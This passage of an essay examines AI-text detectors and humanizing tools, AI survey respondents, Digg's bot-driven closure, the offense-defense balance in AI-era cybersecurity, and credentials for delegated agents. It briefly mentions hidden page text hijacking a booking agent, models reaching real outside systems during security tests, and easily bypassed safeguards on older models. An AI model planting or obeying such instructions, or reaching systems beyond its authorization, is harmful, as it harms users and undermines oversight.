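Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve each original abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions of the older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues treat these rewrites as a stand-in for the editing help that many institutions allow. That is a little generous, because the prompt went well beyond correcting grammar. It asked for better, more human-sounding prose and required at least some changes. But *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found the same problem with much lighter edits. After "extremely minor" polishing by an old model, Llama-2-7B, Pangram flagged 43% of human texts and GPTZero flagged 65%.

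*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five detectors on reviews of scientific papers and concluded that a rule permitting polishing but banning AI writing would punish too many reviewers who had followed it. A total ban is simpler to state, but some polished reviews would escape it, since GPTZero labelled 10.5% of them human and Pangram 74.7%. Wikipedia's guideline also distinguishes refining text from generating it, which is another reason for its editors not to rely on a detector's score.

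In Karr's test, Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of these abstracts may well contain AI text, so Karr and colleagues call the figures flag rates rather than false positive rates. The results on older abstracts suggest that most of the flags are right. If Pangram's actual false positive rate is no more than 1%, no more than about three of its 50 flags should be mistakes.

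The differences between subjects support the same conclusion. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and only 2% of recent chemistry ones. It flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so theological prose itself doesn't seem to cause false positives. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or their own writing may have drifted towards the vocabulary of chatbots, but the data can't show which.

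Commercial tools that rewrite AI text to look human pose a more serious problem. After one such tool had rewritten the AI versions, Pangram and GPTZero each caught no more than 4% of them. A year earlier, however, Jabarian and Imas had tested a different tool, and The Decoder reports that Pangram mostly withstood it while the other detectors struggled.

Detectors may have caught up since Karr's test. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 commercial tools from the October 2026 round of a public ranking. Seven commercial detectors scored each tool's output, and the average probability of human authorship ranged from 0.13 for the least successful tool to 0.96 for the most successful. The least successful tool came from the same company as the one that had beaten both detectors in Karr's test. The texts, settings and mix of detectors differed, so this doesn't prove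 that detectors caught up, but the 4% figure can't be assumed to hold in other tests.

Rewriting also damages the text. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, but when Wang and colleagues counted just numbers and names, the range was still 11–58%. Spammers won't care about these errors, but someone trying to slip an article into an encyclopedia should, because an editor can check a date without knowing who wrote the article.

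Wang and colleagues also tested five detectors, none of them Pangram or GPTZero, on 92 passages from American federal agencies and on AI rewrites of the same material. Four had an AUROC of 0.65–0.69 when an open model wrote the rewrites. The fifth reached 0.864, but at its middle threshold it misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI.

Detectors can also wrongly flag honest writers because of changes to their text that no reader would notice. Shill and Nandi set nine open detectors to flag 1% of clean human text, then altered human and machine text in the same ways. Some alterations, such as formatting changes, left the words intact. In the worst cases, detectors flagged 98% of the altered human documents in one collection and all of them in another. A stronger version of one detector did better on clean text but flagged nearly every altered human document, while the weaker version flagged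 2%. Cleaning up the text before scoring it fixed most of these errors, though it couldn't undo changes to the words themselves. Any site that uses a detector should do this cleanup first.

### When most flags are wrong

A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce many false accusations, because people write most of the posts on an ordinary forum. Suppose AI wrote 500 of a forum's 10,000 posts, and the forum's detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human posts. It would flag 450 AI posts and 95 human posts.

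| | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector catches 90% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| Detector catches 4% | 20 | 95 | 83% |

The second row shows what happens if AI users adopt a rewriting tool as effective as the one in Karr's test. The detector flags people at the same rate as before, but most of its flags are now wrong. The moderators would see the total number of flags fall from 545 to 115, and might well conclude that their policy was working.

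Even with a stricter threshold, most flags can still be wrong. If the forum could halve its false positive rate to 0.5% and still catch 4% of AI posts, about 70% of flags would be mistakes. The share of AI posts matters just as much. If AI wrote half of the 10,000 posts and the detector caught 90% of them at the original 1% false positive rate, only about 1% of flags would be mistakes. Detectors are therefore more trustworthy on sites where AI posts are already common than on sites where they are still rare.

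### Puzzles and surveys

Sites can also watch what visitors do, but CAPTCHAs no longer help much. Porcelli cites research on seven solving services and six AI agents that found CAPTCHA-based defences broadly ineffective. Agents still fail some newer tests that require a realistic sequence of actions, but a solver that adapts can recover within months. The puzzles have also become harder for people, so each new round inconveniences genuine visitors more and delays solvers for less time.

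Online surveys are a useful test case because researchers pay strangers to answer them and rarely see who does. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that kept a consistent persona and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

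This showed what an agent could do, but not how many agents were answering surveys. Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, funded a study to find out. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses probably came from older scripted bots, because they were poor, while real chatbots outscored people on nearly every measure. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders test its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), including some of the study's researchers, replied that Westwood had overstated his case. They published the reply themselves after the journal PNAS rejected it.

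The best evidence comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, so they could be sure these participants were human. Several tests weren't useful because people failed them too often. Five worked well, including one based on typing patterns. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of these five, while every commercial agent given simple instructions failed at least one.

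They then ran the survey on seven platforms. The failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that used Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not statistically different from that of the people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers from a chatbot. The low rates on some platforms seem to be partly due to enrolment checks, which make it hard to launch many agents at once.

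Six agents whose designers hadn't seen the tests all failed. The designer of a seventh knew all the tests and could practise on them, and the finished agent was never caught. It didn't attempt one of the five tests, a version of reCAPTCHA, because getting round it would have broken the terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

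Nobody would use it to make money, but an interest group that wanted to shift a poll could buy 1,000 false responses for $6,230. That is cheap for a political campaign, and running costs may fall. Keeping the tests secret also helps, and Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing them. Commercial text detectors can't rely on secrecy as much, because a customer who wants to evade one can check drafts against it.

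### What happened to Digg

Digg, once a popular site where users voted on links, is the best-known case of detection failing to protect a community. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought the brand back in 2025 and revived it with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. According to 9to5Mac, the new Digg promised to fight AI spam by combining several signs of authentic participation. It opened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed two months later (TechSpot, 2026).

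Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026) that spammers arrived within hours because links from Digg still counted in Google's rankings. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors. "None of it was enough," he wrote, and Digg could no longer trust its votes and comments. Votes are especially hard to check because they contain no text for a detector to examine.

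Another reason Mezzell gave was that Digg had underestimated the pull of established platforms, whose network effects he called "a wall". People join a forum because other people are already there, so a new one has to persuade whole groups to move. *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026), a news agency report carried by Aaj News, cites both the bots and Digg's failure to find a market against established rivals. On the blog Set Side B, a user of the new site disputes the bot explanation and complains about Digg's own use of AI for moderation and summaries.

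Competition probably mattered at least as much as bots in Digg's closure. Reddit removes more accounts on an average day than Digg banned in two months and is still running, so a large number of bans alone can't explain a closure. The two problems also made each other worse, since fake voters can more easily take over a site with few real ones. Digg never published how many bots it missed or what share of votes they cast, and a company that has just laid off staff has reason to prefer an explanation that applies to the whole internet. The case is good evidence that commercial detection tools couldn't secure a small site's votes, but weak evidence that bots alone can destroy a community.

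Digg relaunched as a site that collects news about AI. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that the site began by following 1,000 known people in the field on the social network X. This avoids much of the detection problem, because Digg chose its sources in advance and doesn't have to work out whether each one is a person.

### Which uses are still worth having

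A detector is worth using where its mistakes do little harm and the people it targets don't try hard to evade it. Bulk spam fits well because a site can restore a comment it removed by mistake, and most spammers earn little from each post and may not bother to rewrite it. The survey tests work for a similar reason, at least while beating them costs more than the survey pays.

Detectors can also help moderators decide what to read first. On the forum in the example, a moderator with a good detector would read 545 posts instead of 10,000 and find 450 of the 500 AI posts. If rewriting cut detection to 4%, the moderator would read 115 posts and find 20. That is still better than the six or so they would find in 115 random posts, but the other 480 AI posts would stay up.

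Detectors can measure trends in a large group even when individual results are unreliable. The admissions researchers could compare flag rates before and after ChatGPT's release, and the earlier rates show roughly how many false flags to expect. The comparison would undercount AI use if many applicants used rewriting tools.

A detector's score shouldn't settle a case against one person. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a university that received 20,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag 100 of them, and the low error rate would make each accusation look credible. A student who had used AI only to tidy the grammar might get the same score as one who had it write everything, while a determined cheat with a rewriting tool could get a lower score than either. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking authors to explain their work. This takes far longer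 than running a detector, so institutions can do it for only a few cases.

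## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The one survey agent that was never caught cost more to run than the survey paid, so cheats had no reason to use it. Many defences work because beating them would cost attackers more than it's worth. Researchers in international security use the term "offense-defense balance" for the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it. AI makes both attack and defence cheaper, so the balance depends on which gets cheaper faster.

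### From borders to software

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 about the security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to feel safe make its neighbours feel threatened. He argued that the dilemma gets worse when attack is easier than defence, because frightened countries then have more reason to strike first. He described the balance between attack and defence by how far a given amount of spending goes on each side and how much a country gains by striking first.

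Most later writers kept only the comparison of spending. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces defending it. If an attacker needs $3 million of troops to beat $1 million of defending troops, the balance is 3:1.

Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, but a wall along the whole border is a serious obstacle. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's successful invasion plan depended on the gap.

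They applied the same reasoning to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defenders independently find *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders missed, so the expected number of zero days is

*S* = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

as long as neither *A* nor *D* is larger than *N*. For a system with 100 flaws, the results are as follows.

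| Flaws the defenders find | Zero days if the attacker makes the same effort | Zero days if the attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds 10, they will have about one in common, so the defenders' work barely hinders the attacker. If each finds 90, they will have about 81 in common. More effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defenders later. Once the defenders have found every flaw, further effort by the attacker makes no difference.

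Garfinkel and Dafoe applied this to automated flaw-finding, which was still fairly weak in 2019. They thought its short-term effect could go either way. More searching helps attackers at first, but automated tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. If both sides' AI systems found the same 50 flaws, the attacker in the table would have no zero days instead of 25. In the long run, they expected defenders to win if their tools could find the great majority of flaws faster than developers introduced new ones.

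The model counts a flaw as closed as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. If an organisation installs only 90% of the fixes before attackers arrive, each zero in the last row becomes a 10. More searching can't remove those ten flaws, because the defenders have already found them.

Some kinds of attack never reach the stage where defence wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. If it fires a fixed number of interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a fixed chance of missing, then doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the hits on the ship. To stop every missile, the defenders would have to fill the sky so densely with interceptors that the interceptors would start getting in one another's way.

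### A hundred times as many attempts

Online filters are often more like missile defence than like fixing flaws, because more attempts mean more successes. Suppose a filter misses 1% of scam messages, so 10 out of 1,000 get through. If AI lets the scammers send 100,000, then 1,000 get through at the same miss rate. To bring that back down to 10, the miss rate would have to fall to 0.01%.

Defenders could make a filter a hundred times better by combining checks. If each check catches 90% of the scams that reach it, and the checks fail independently, two checks let through 1% and four let through 0.01%. Going from two checks to four therefore makes up for a hundredfold increase in attempts. This is affordable if each check is a small AI model. However, more checks also block more genuine messages. If each check stops 1% of them, two checks stop about 2% and four stop nearly 4%. Checks that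 run on the same model will probably also miss many of the same scams, so adding more of them helps much less.

Limiting successes to 10 is enough for a mail provider, but it is useless if one success does all the damage, as when an intruder needs only one way into a company's network. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 100,000 attempts, the miss rate would have to be about one in ten million.

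Defenders have the best chance where they can share their work. A developer who fixes a flaw in a widely used program protects everyone who installs the fix, while a filter has to judge every new message separately. Early access to strong models also helps, because defenders can search for flaws before attackers have comparable models. If they fix 60 of 100 flaws in that time, attackers can exploit only the other 40.

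Defenders do worst where a person has to approve every step, because a hundred times as many alerts would need a hundred times as many people. Installing upgrades slowly also puts defenders at a disadvantage. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing computer systems that were not designed for today's threats, while AI keeps finding serious flaws in them.

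### Record numbers of fixes

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that searched open-source programs for planted flaws and patched them without human help. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws, patched 43 of them, and found 18 real flaws as well. The average task cost about $152. The contest showed that finding and fixing flaws could both be cheap, although it used chosen programs and no business depended on the patches.

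Defenders then got early access to stronger models. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because the model was so good at finding flaws. In April 2026 it gave the model to a group of large software and security companies so that they could fix their own products first.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a speech that the volunteers and companies behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched over a thousand in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Record reported that the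 NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had earlier told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" because AI could reveal years' worth of hidden flaws in a short time.

Defenders should see roughly this at the right-hand end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. But the number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain. Twelve hundred fixes would be very good news if Microsoft's products had 1,300 flaws and much less so if they had 50,000, and nobody knows which figure is closer.

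### Attacks on old weaknesses

Attacks rose later than fixes did. In September, software makers were already issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts had still not seen one by Horne's speech on 3 November. Three weeks later, NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true if attacks had risen much less than the number of newly found flaws, or if victims took weeks to report the attacks.

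The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attackers using agent software that security professionals had built to test their own defences. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), these agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. However, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and NCSC officials judged that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks they had seen. The attacks are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them, though the officials warned that future tools might be stealthier.

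Attackers have not needed the best models to carry out AI-assisted hacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly hand decisions to AI agents. Some use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with very basic instructions took 90 minutes to find a way in. Giving defenders early access to the strongest model does little for a hospital that hasn't installed security fixes released last year.

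The NCSC thinks good practice would stop nearly all these attacks. That is reassuring about the technology, but organisations have had the same advice for many years, and many didn't follow it even when attackers were slow. An earlier NCSC assessment predicted that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders had found the flaws in these systems but hadn't closed them everywhere.

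Attackers may not have to rely on old weaknesses for long. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the test contained no planted flaw. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December and advised organisations to install fixes within hours.

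Hours may still be too slow for some flaws. Rajan Menon reposted a thread by the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth, who put the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attackers start using a flaw, on average, a week before its maker releases a fix. Perlroth gave no source for the figure. It presumably covers only exploited flaws, and a few that attackers used months before a fix could pull the mean below zero even if most were first exploited after one.

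The figure is consistent with the NCSC's account because it averages over flaws, whereas the NCSC was describing incidents. One neglected old flaw can lead to thousands of break-ins, while a flaw that attackers discover first may be used against only a few valuable targets. Fast patching protects most organisations from attacks on old flaws, but it can't protect anyone from attacks on a newly discovered flaw until a fix exists.

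### When the fix causes the outage

Installing fixes faster also carries risks. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft's email and office services, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI tools have uncovered, which can cause new glitches. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

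The link to AI is strongest for the NSA outage. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the director of national intelligence and several other sources traced it to the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language. For the other outages, Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports that officials and lawmakers think hurried patching was the likely cause. They may well be right, but they are applying one explanation to several unrelated organisations with different systems, and large companies had outages long before AI could find flaws.

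Even very reliable fixes can cause trouble in large numbers. Suppose each fix has a 0.1% chance of breaking something important. An organisation that installs 60 in a month has about a 6% chance of a breakage. If it installs 1,200, the chance is about 70%. Testing each fix first would lower the risk, but attackers could use the flaw it repairs in the meantime.

This problem is part of why David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more, at least for now. Martin (2026) covers his post on the subject in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, which suits automated tools, and a failed attempt loses the attacker little. A defender's AI often gets no clear signal of success, and it has to act on the live system it is protecting. If it makes a mistake, it can take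 down the company's network as thoroughly as an attacker would, and Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between the two.

Chismon's argument applies to repairs and emergency responses on running systems. It applies much less to developers who use AI to find flaws before they release a program, because they get a clear signal too (the test input either crashes the program or doesn't) and a failed patch harms nobody. He recommends that organisations start with low-risk uses, and the NCSC offers a framework for judging the risk of an automated action, based partly on how far its effects reach and whether people can reverse it. An agent that blocks one suspicious login for ten minutes would be a reasonable first use.

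The former NSA cybersecurity director Rob Joyce compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. Organisations that repair their neglected systems, before or after an attack, may end up safer than they are now. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* similarly expects attackers to gain in the near term, with stronger defences possible later. Both views fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, although neither the curve nor Joyce's comparison shows when things will improve.

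### Fraud and persuasion

Garfinkel and Dafoe left scams and phishing for future work, and their reasons for expecting defence to win eventually don't apply well to these attacks. Scammers can keep inventing stories, whereas a program has a finite number of flaws. Teaching one person to recognise a scam also doesn't protect others in the way that a software fix works on every copy of a program. Even people with a warden aren't safe, since about 30% of those in the *LLM Wardens* study still made the manipulator's preferred choice with a warden watching.

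Defenders can fix some of the systems around the person being targeted. If a bank holds every large first payment to a new account for a day, the delay helps against any scam that ends in such a payment, including new ones. This one change protects all the bank's customers, much as a software patch would. It also delays honest house buyers, and scammers can ask for smaller sums or gift cards instead, but there are far fewer ways to move money quickly than there are lies a scammer could tell.

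Political persuasion involves no payment that a defender could delay. But a persuader, unlike an intruder, gains almost nothing from a single success. A campaign that needs to change 10,000 votes and succeeds with 1% of the people it approaches has to reach a million people. If wardens or public warnings halve its success rate, it has to reach two million, and a small country may not have that many voters. Partial protection is therefore worth more against mass persuasion than against intrusion. Limiting false identities also helps, because it restricts how large a crowd the campaign can fake.

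That reasoning fails when the target is one powerful person. An AI trying to get a particular official to approve a particular decision needs to succeed only once and can study the official for months.

### Does obeying the law put defenders at a disadvantage?

People who expect attackers to win often argue that attackers can ignore laws that defenders have to obey. Attackers can steal computing time, hijack other people's machines and buy access to models from illegal resellers, as some attackers in the NCSC's account did.

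Most cyber-defence can be done without breaking any law. A company is free to search its own code, patch its own servers and read its own logs. Lawful defenders also have advantages over attackers. They can see the source code and talk openly to suppliers, and the police can arrest people and seize equipment on their behalf. The head start that Anthropic gave software companies was available only to organisations it could identify and trust.

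The law restricts defenders when the vulnerable machines belong to somebody else. If thousands of small businesses leave a known flaw unpatched and attackers use their machines to launch further attacks, the victims of those attacks can't legally break in and install the fix. Letting their AI do this would be risky even if it were legal. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real outside systems during security tests, which suggests that an agent sent to chase attackers might enter systems it wasn't meant to.

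Governments can reduce this difficulty for systems they are responsible for. Britain is building Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure. The NCSC envisions "red" agents that look for weaknesses while "blue" agents detect and contain breaches at machine speed, according to Futurescot. Chismon, whose agency is building Cyber Shield, acknowledges that making such autonomous actions safe is still an unsolved problem.

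Attackers have an advantage here mostly because they don't care what they break, so the problem would remain even without the law. A company is already free to let an agent rewrite all its firewall rules overnight, but it holds back because the agent might cut off its customers and somebody would be held responsible.

Restrictions on defenders do more harm in persuasion, where honesty limits them as much as the law does. A scammer can pretend to be a bank, a grandson or 500 concerned neighbours, while honest defenders can use only warnings and true information, which people may find less interesting.

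### What disconnection can do

In December, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet as well as patch faster. Reducing exposure is segregation applied to machines, and it keeps out both human intruders and AI agents without having to tell them apart.

Segregation lowers *N*, the number of flaws, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side can find 50, which leaves the attacker with 25 zero days. If half the flaws are in services that don't need to be online, the organisation can disconnect those services. Its defenders can then concentrate on the other 50 flaws and find them all, so the attacker has no zero days. This moves the defenders to the end of the curve where they win, without any improvement in their AI. Real services don't divide so neatly, but segregation still leaves counter-AI with fewer flaws to find.

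The gain is limited because some systems have to be online to be useful. A hospital can take an old scanner off the internet with little disruption, though technicians may then have to update it in person. It can't do the same to the system that patients use to book appointments, and an online bank can't disconnect without losing its customers.

Disconnected systems also need maintenance, and people have to move data and software in and out of them. The Iranian nuclear facility at Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, but the American and Israeli Stuxnet attack still reached them. The NSA system that failed in November was an internal one that employees used to share classified information, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Keeping the public out of it didn't remove the need to patch it, or the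 risk that the patch would break it. A disconnected system can even become more dangerous over time if its owners skip updates because it is isolated, since anyone who gets in will find many old flaws.

A forum or marketplace can't disconnect from the people it serves, but it can use a gate to limit the number of attempts. Suppose scammers could send 100,000 messages through unlimited free accounts, and the site's filter misses 1% of them. The site then requires a personhood credential for each account and lets each account message ten strangers a day. If the scammers can rent only 100 credentials, they can send only 1,000 messages a day, of which about 10 get through. That is the same number as before AI made the messages cheap, and the site hasn't had to improve its filter. However, the limit also applies to genuine newcomers.

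## What happens when people send agents in their place?

A limit on each person's accounts or messages assumes that people visit a site themselves, but many now send an agent to shop, read or write for them. A site that checks only whether a visitor is a human or an AI will therefore turn away some welcome visitors and admit some unwelcome ones.

### Four visitors

Suppose a blind woman buys her groceries through an agent that describes the photographs on a page and fills in the forms. A rule against AI agents would shut her out, although she is an ordinary customer. Screen readers, which read pages aloud, have long done part of this job. An agent also chooses what to read out and which buttons to press, but the shop has little reason to mind if the agent places the order she wanted.

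Another customer could use the shop unaided but sends an agent to save time. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional Assistant for this. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The buyer wants the agent to succeed, and so does a small firm that sells kettles through the site. The site's owner may not, because the agent ignores the advertisements and suggestions on the way to the checkout.

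A man who posts AI-drafted comments under his own name would pass any personhood check. If he uses a chatbot to put a real complaint about air quality into good English, the air-quality board should want to hear it. If he posts 40 drafts a day to a discussion forum and barely reads them, its moderators will probably want to remove him. He is human in both cases, so the check doesn't help the board or the moderators decide whether to accept his comments.

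Finally, one person may run a hundred agents, each of which can truthfully say that a person authorised it. This matters little if the agents are checking the weather, but if they are queuing for concert tickets, their owner gets a hundred chances while everyone else gets one. The problem is older than language models. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG over software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce tickets.

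In all four cases, the site's operators would learn more by asking who is responsible for the visitor, what that person authorised, and how much that person is already doing on the site.

### Admitting agents that someone answers for

This suggests a third option besides excluding agents and fighting them with AI. A site could admit an agent if an identifiable person or company is responsible for it, but the site would need a way to verify this. Four methods exist or are under development, and each verifies a different part.

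*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes authenticated delegation, a way for a person to authorise an agent and set its limits. Tobin South co-wrote both this paper and *Personhood credentials*. The paper extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems behind many "sign in with" buttons. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. OpenID Connect adds a signed token with information about the person.

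Suppose Marta, who joined the people-only forum earlier, wants a flight to Lisbon. She logs in to her identity provider and authorises one agent to search for flights and spend up to $400 before Friday. The agent shows the airline a signed record of this permission. The airline checks the signature and refuses any purchase outside the limits. Marta can also revoke the permission.

Marta's agent may pass part of the job to other agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires systems to check the whole chain of permissions, and no agent may pass on broader permissions than its own. But this doesn't necessarily limit total spending. If Marta's agent passes its $400 limit to each of three helpers, every link in the chain is valid, yet the helpers can spend a total of $1,200 unless somebody tracks their combined spending. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026)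 found in *AI Identity* that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but that no deployed standard verifies longer chains.

Agent identifiers are more useful after something has gone wrong. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier with information attached, like an aircraft's registration number. If MJ Rathbun had carried an identifier that led to its operator, Scott Shambaugh would have known whom to ask to switch it off.

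Signed requests show which company is operating an agent. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, the company publishes a public key, and its agent signs each request with the matching private key. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. Anyone can write a company's name in a request, but the signature check will fail without that company's private key.

World's AgentKit is meant to link an agent to the World ID of the person behind it. A site could then recognise that a hundred agents belong to one person without learning who that person is.

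| Method | What it proves | Who can check | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | A particular user authorised this agent, within stated limits | A site that trusts the user's identity provider | That the user has only one account, or that the agent will do what the user meant |
| Agent identifier | Which instance acted and who is responsible, if the record is accurate | The site, or an investigator afterwards | That the agent showing the identifier is its rightful holder, unless a signature backs it |
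| Signed request | The request came from whoever holds the company's key | Any site that fetches the public key | That any customer asked for the visit |
| World's agent credential | A person with a World ID backs the agent | A site that accepts World ID | Who the person is, what they authorised, or whether they rented out the credential |

None of these methods can guarantee an agent's behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model can respond differently to the same input, and that an attacker can plant instructions in what an agent reads without compromising its credentials. Hidden text on a hotel's web page could cause Marta's agent to book the wrong room, and her authorisation would still be valid. The spending limit at least caps her loss at $400.

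It may also be unclear who should bear that loss. As of April 2026, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, according to Otsuka and colleagues. Even with such a framework, many organisations couldn't easily trace a mistake to one agent. Only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

### The argument against indiscriminate exclusion

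*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest defence of admitting agents. It argues that if Marta may use a website, the agent she sends doesn't need a separate right to be there, because it is only her means of using the site. The paper compares the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. A hospital that ignores the relative is overriding the patient. The paper also argues that a site should no more treat Marta differently for using an agent than for using a particular browser.

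A site can forbid a user to share her account with a friend. Pattison and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify forbidding an agent, because the friend gets something they would otherwise have to pay for, whereas the agent was never going to be a customer. That is true of the agent but not of the company behind it. Perplexity receives screenshots of what its users see, and a company that stands between shops and shoppers could eventually charge shops for recommendations. Pattison and colleagues say that an agent exceeds its authority if it also collects training data for its developer, but a shop can't see what the developer does with the screenshots it receives.

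Pattison and colleagues would limit agents' access. An agent would have to identify itself and the person who authorised it. Where people may browse anonymously, it would only have to show that somebody had authorised it. Sites would have to disclose which agents they block and why. Any restriction would have to address a concrete risk by the least restrictive means that works, and could not do more harm than good. Sites could restrict agents to prevent fraud or server overload, but not to protect themselves from competition. Pattison and colleagues also doubt that sites should be allowed to restrict agents to protect advertising revenue, since the law lets people use ad blockers.

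Server load is a real concern. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one user's query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. Under their test, a site should try a rate limit or a charge before a ban. But much of the load comes from other bots. In Cloudflare data they cite, crawlers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025. A site that bans all automation to stop those crawlers also shuts out blind shoppers who rely on agents.

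Pattison and colleagues would let support groups and other human forums exclude agents when an influx conflicts with the forum's interests. They accept Wikipedia's exclusion of TomWikiAssist, for example. But they would treat such cases as exceptional and require "concrete justification".

This is too much to ask of small communities. Wikipedia can point to its overworked volunteers, but a software project that saves easy tasks for beginners may have no evidence of harm except that a beginner missed a chance to learn. A bereavement group shouldn't need evidence to admit only humans. It would be fairer to demand reasons only from services that people can't easily do without. A small forum could then exclude agents just by saying so, while a dominant shop would have to give reasons. Pattison and colleagues are mainly worried about large platforms, so they could accept this change without giving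 up much.

### Amazon's claim to choose its visitors

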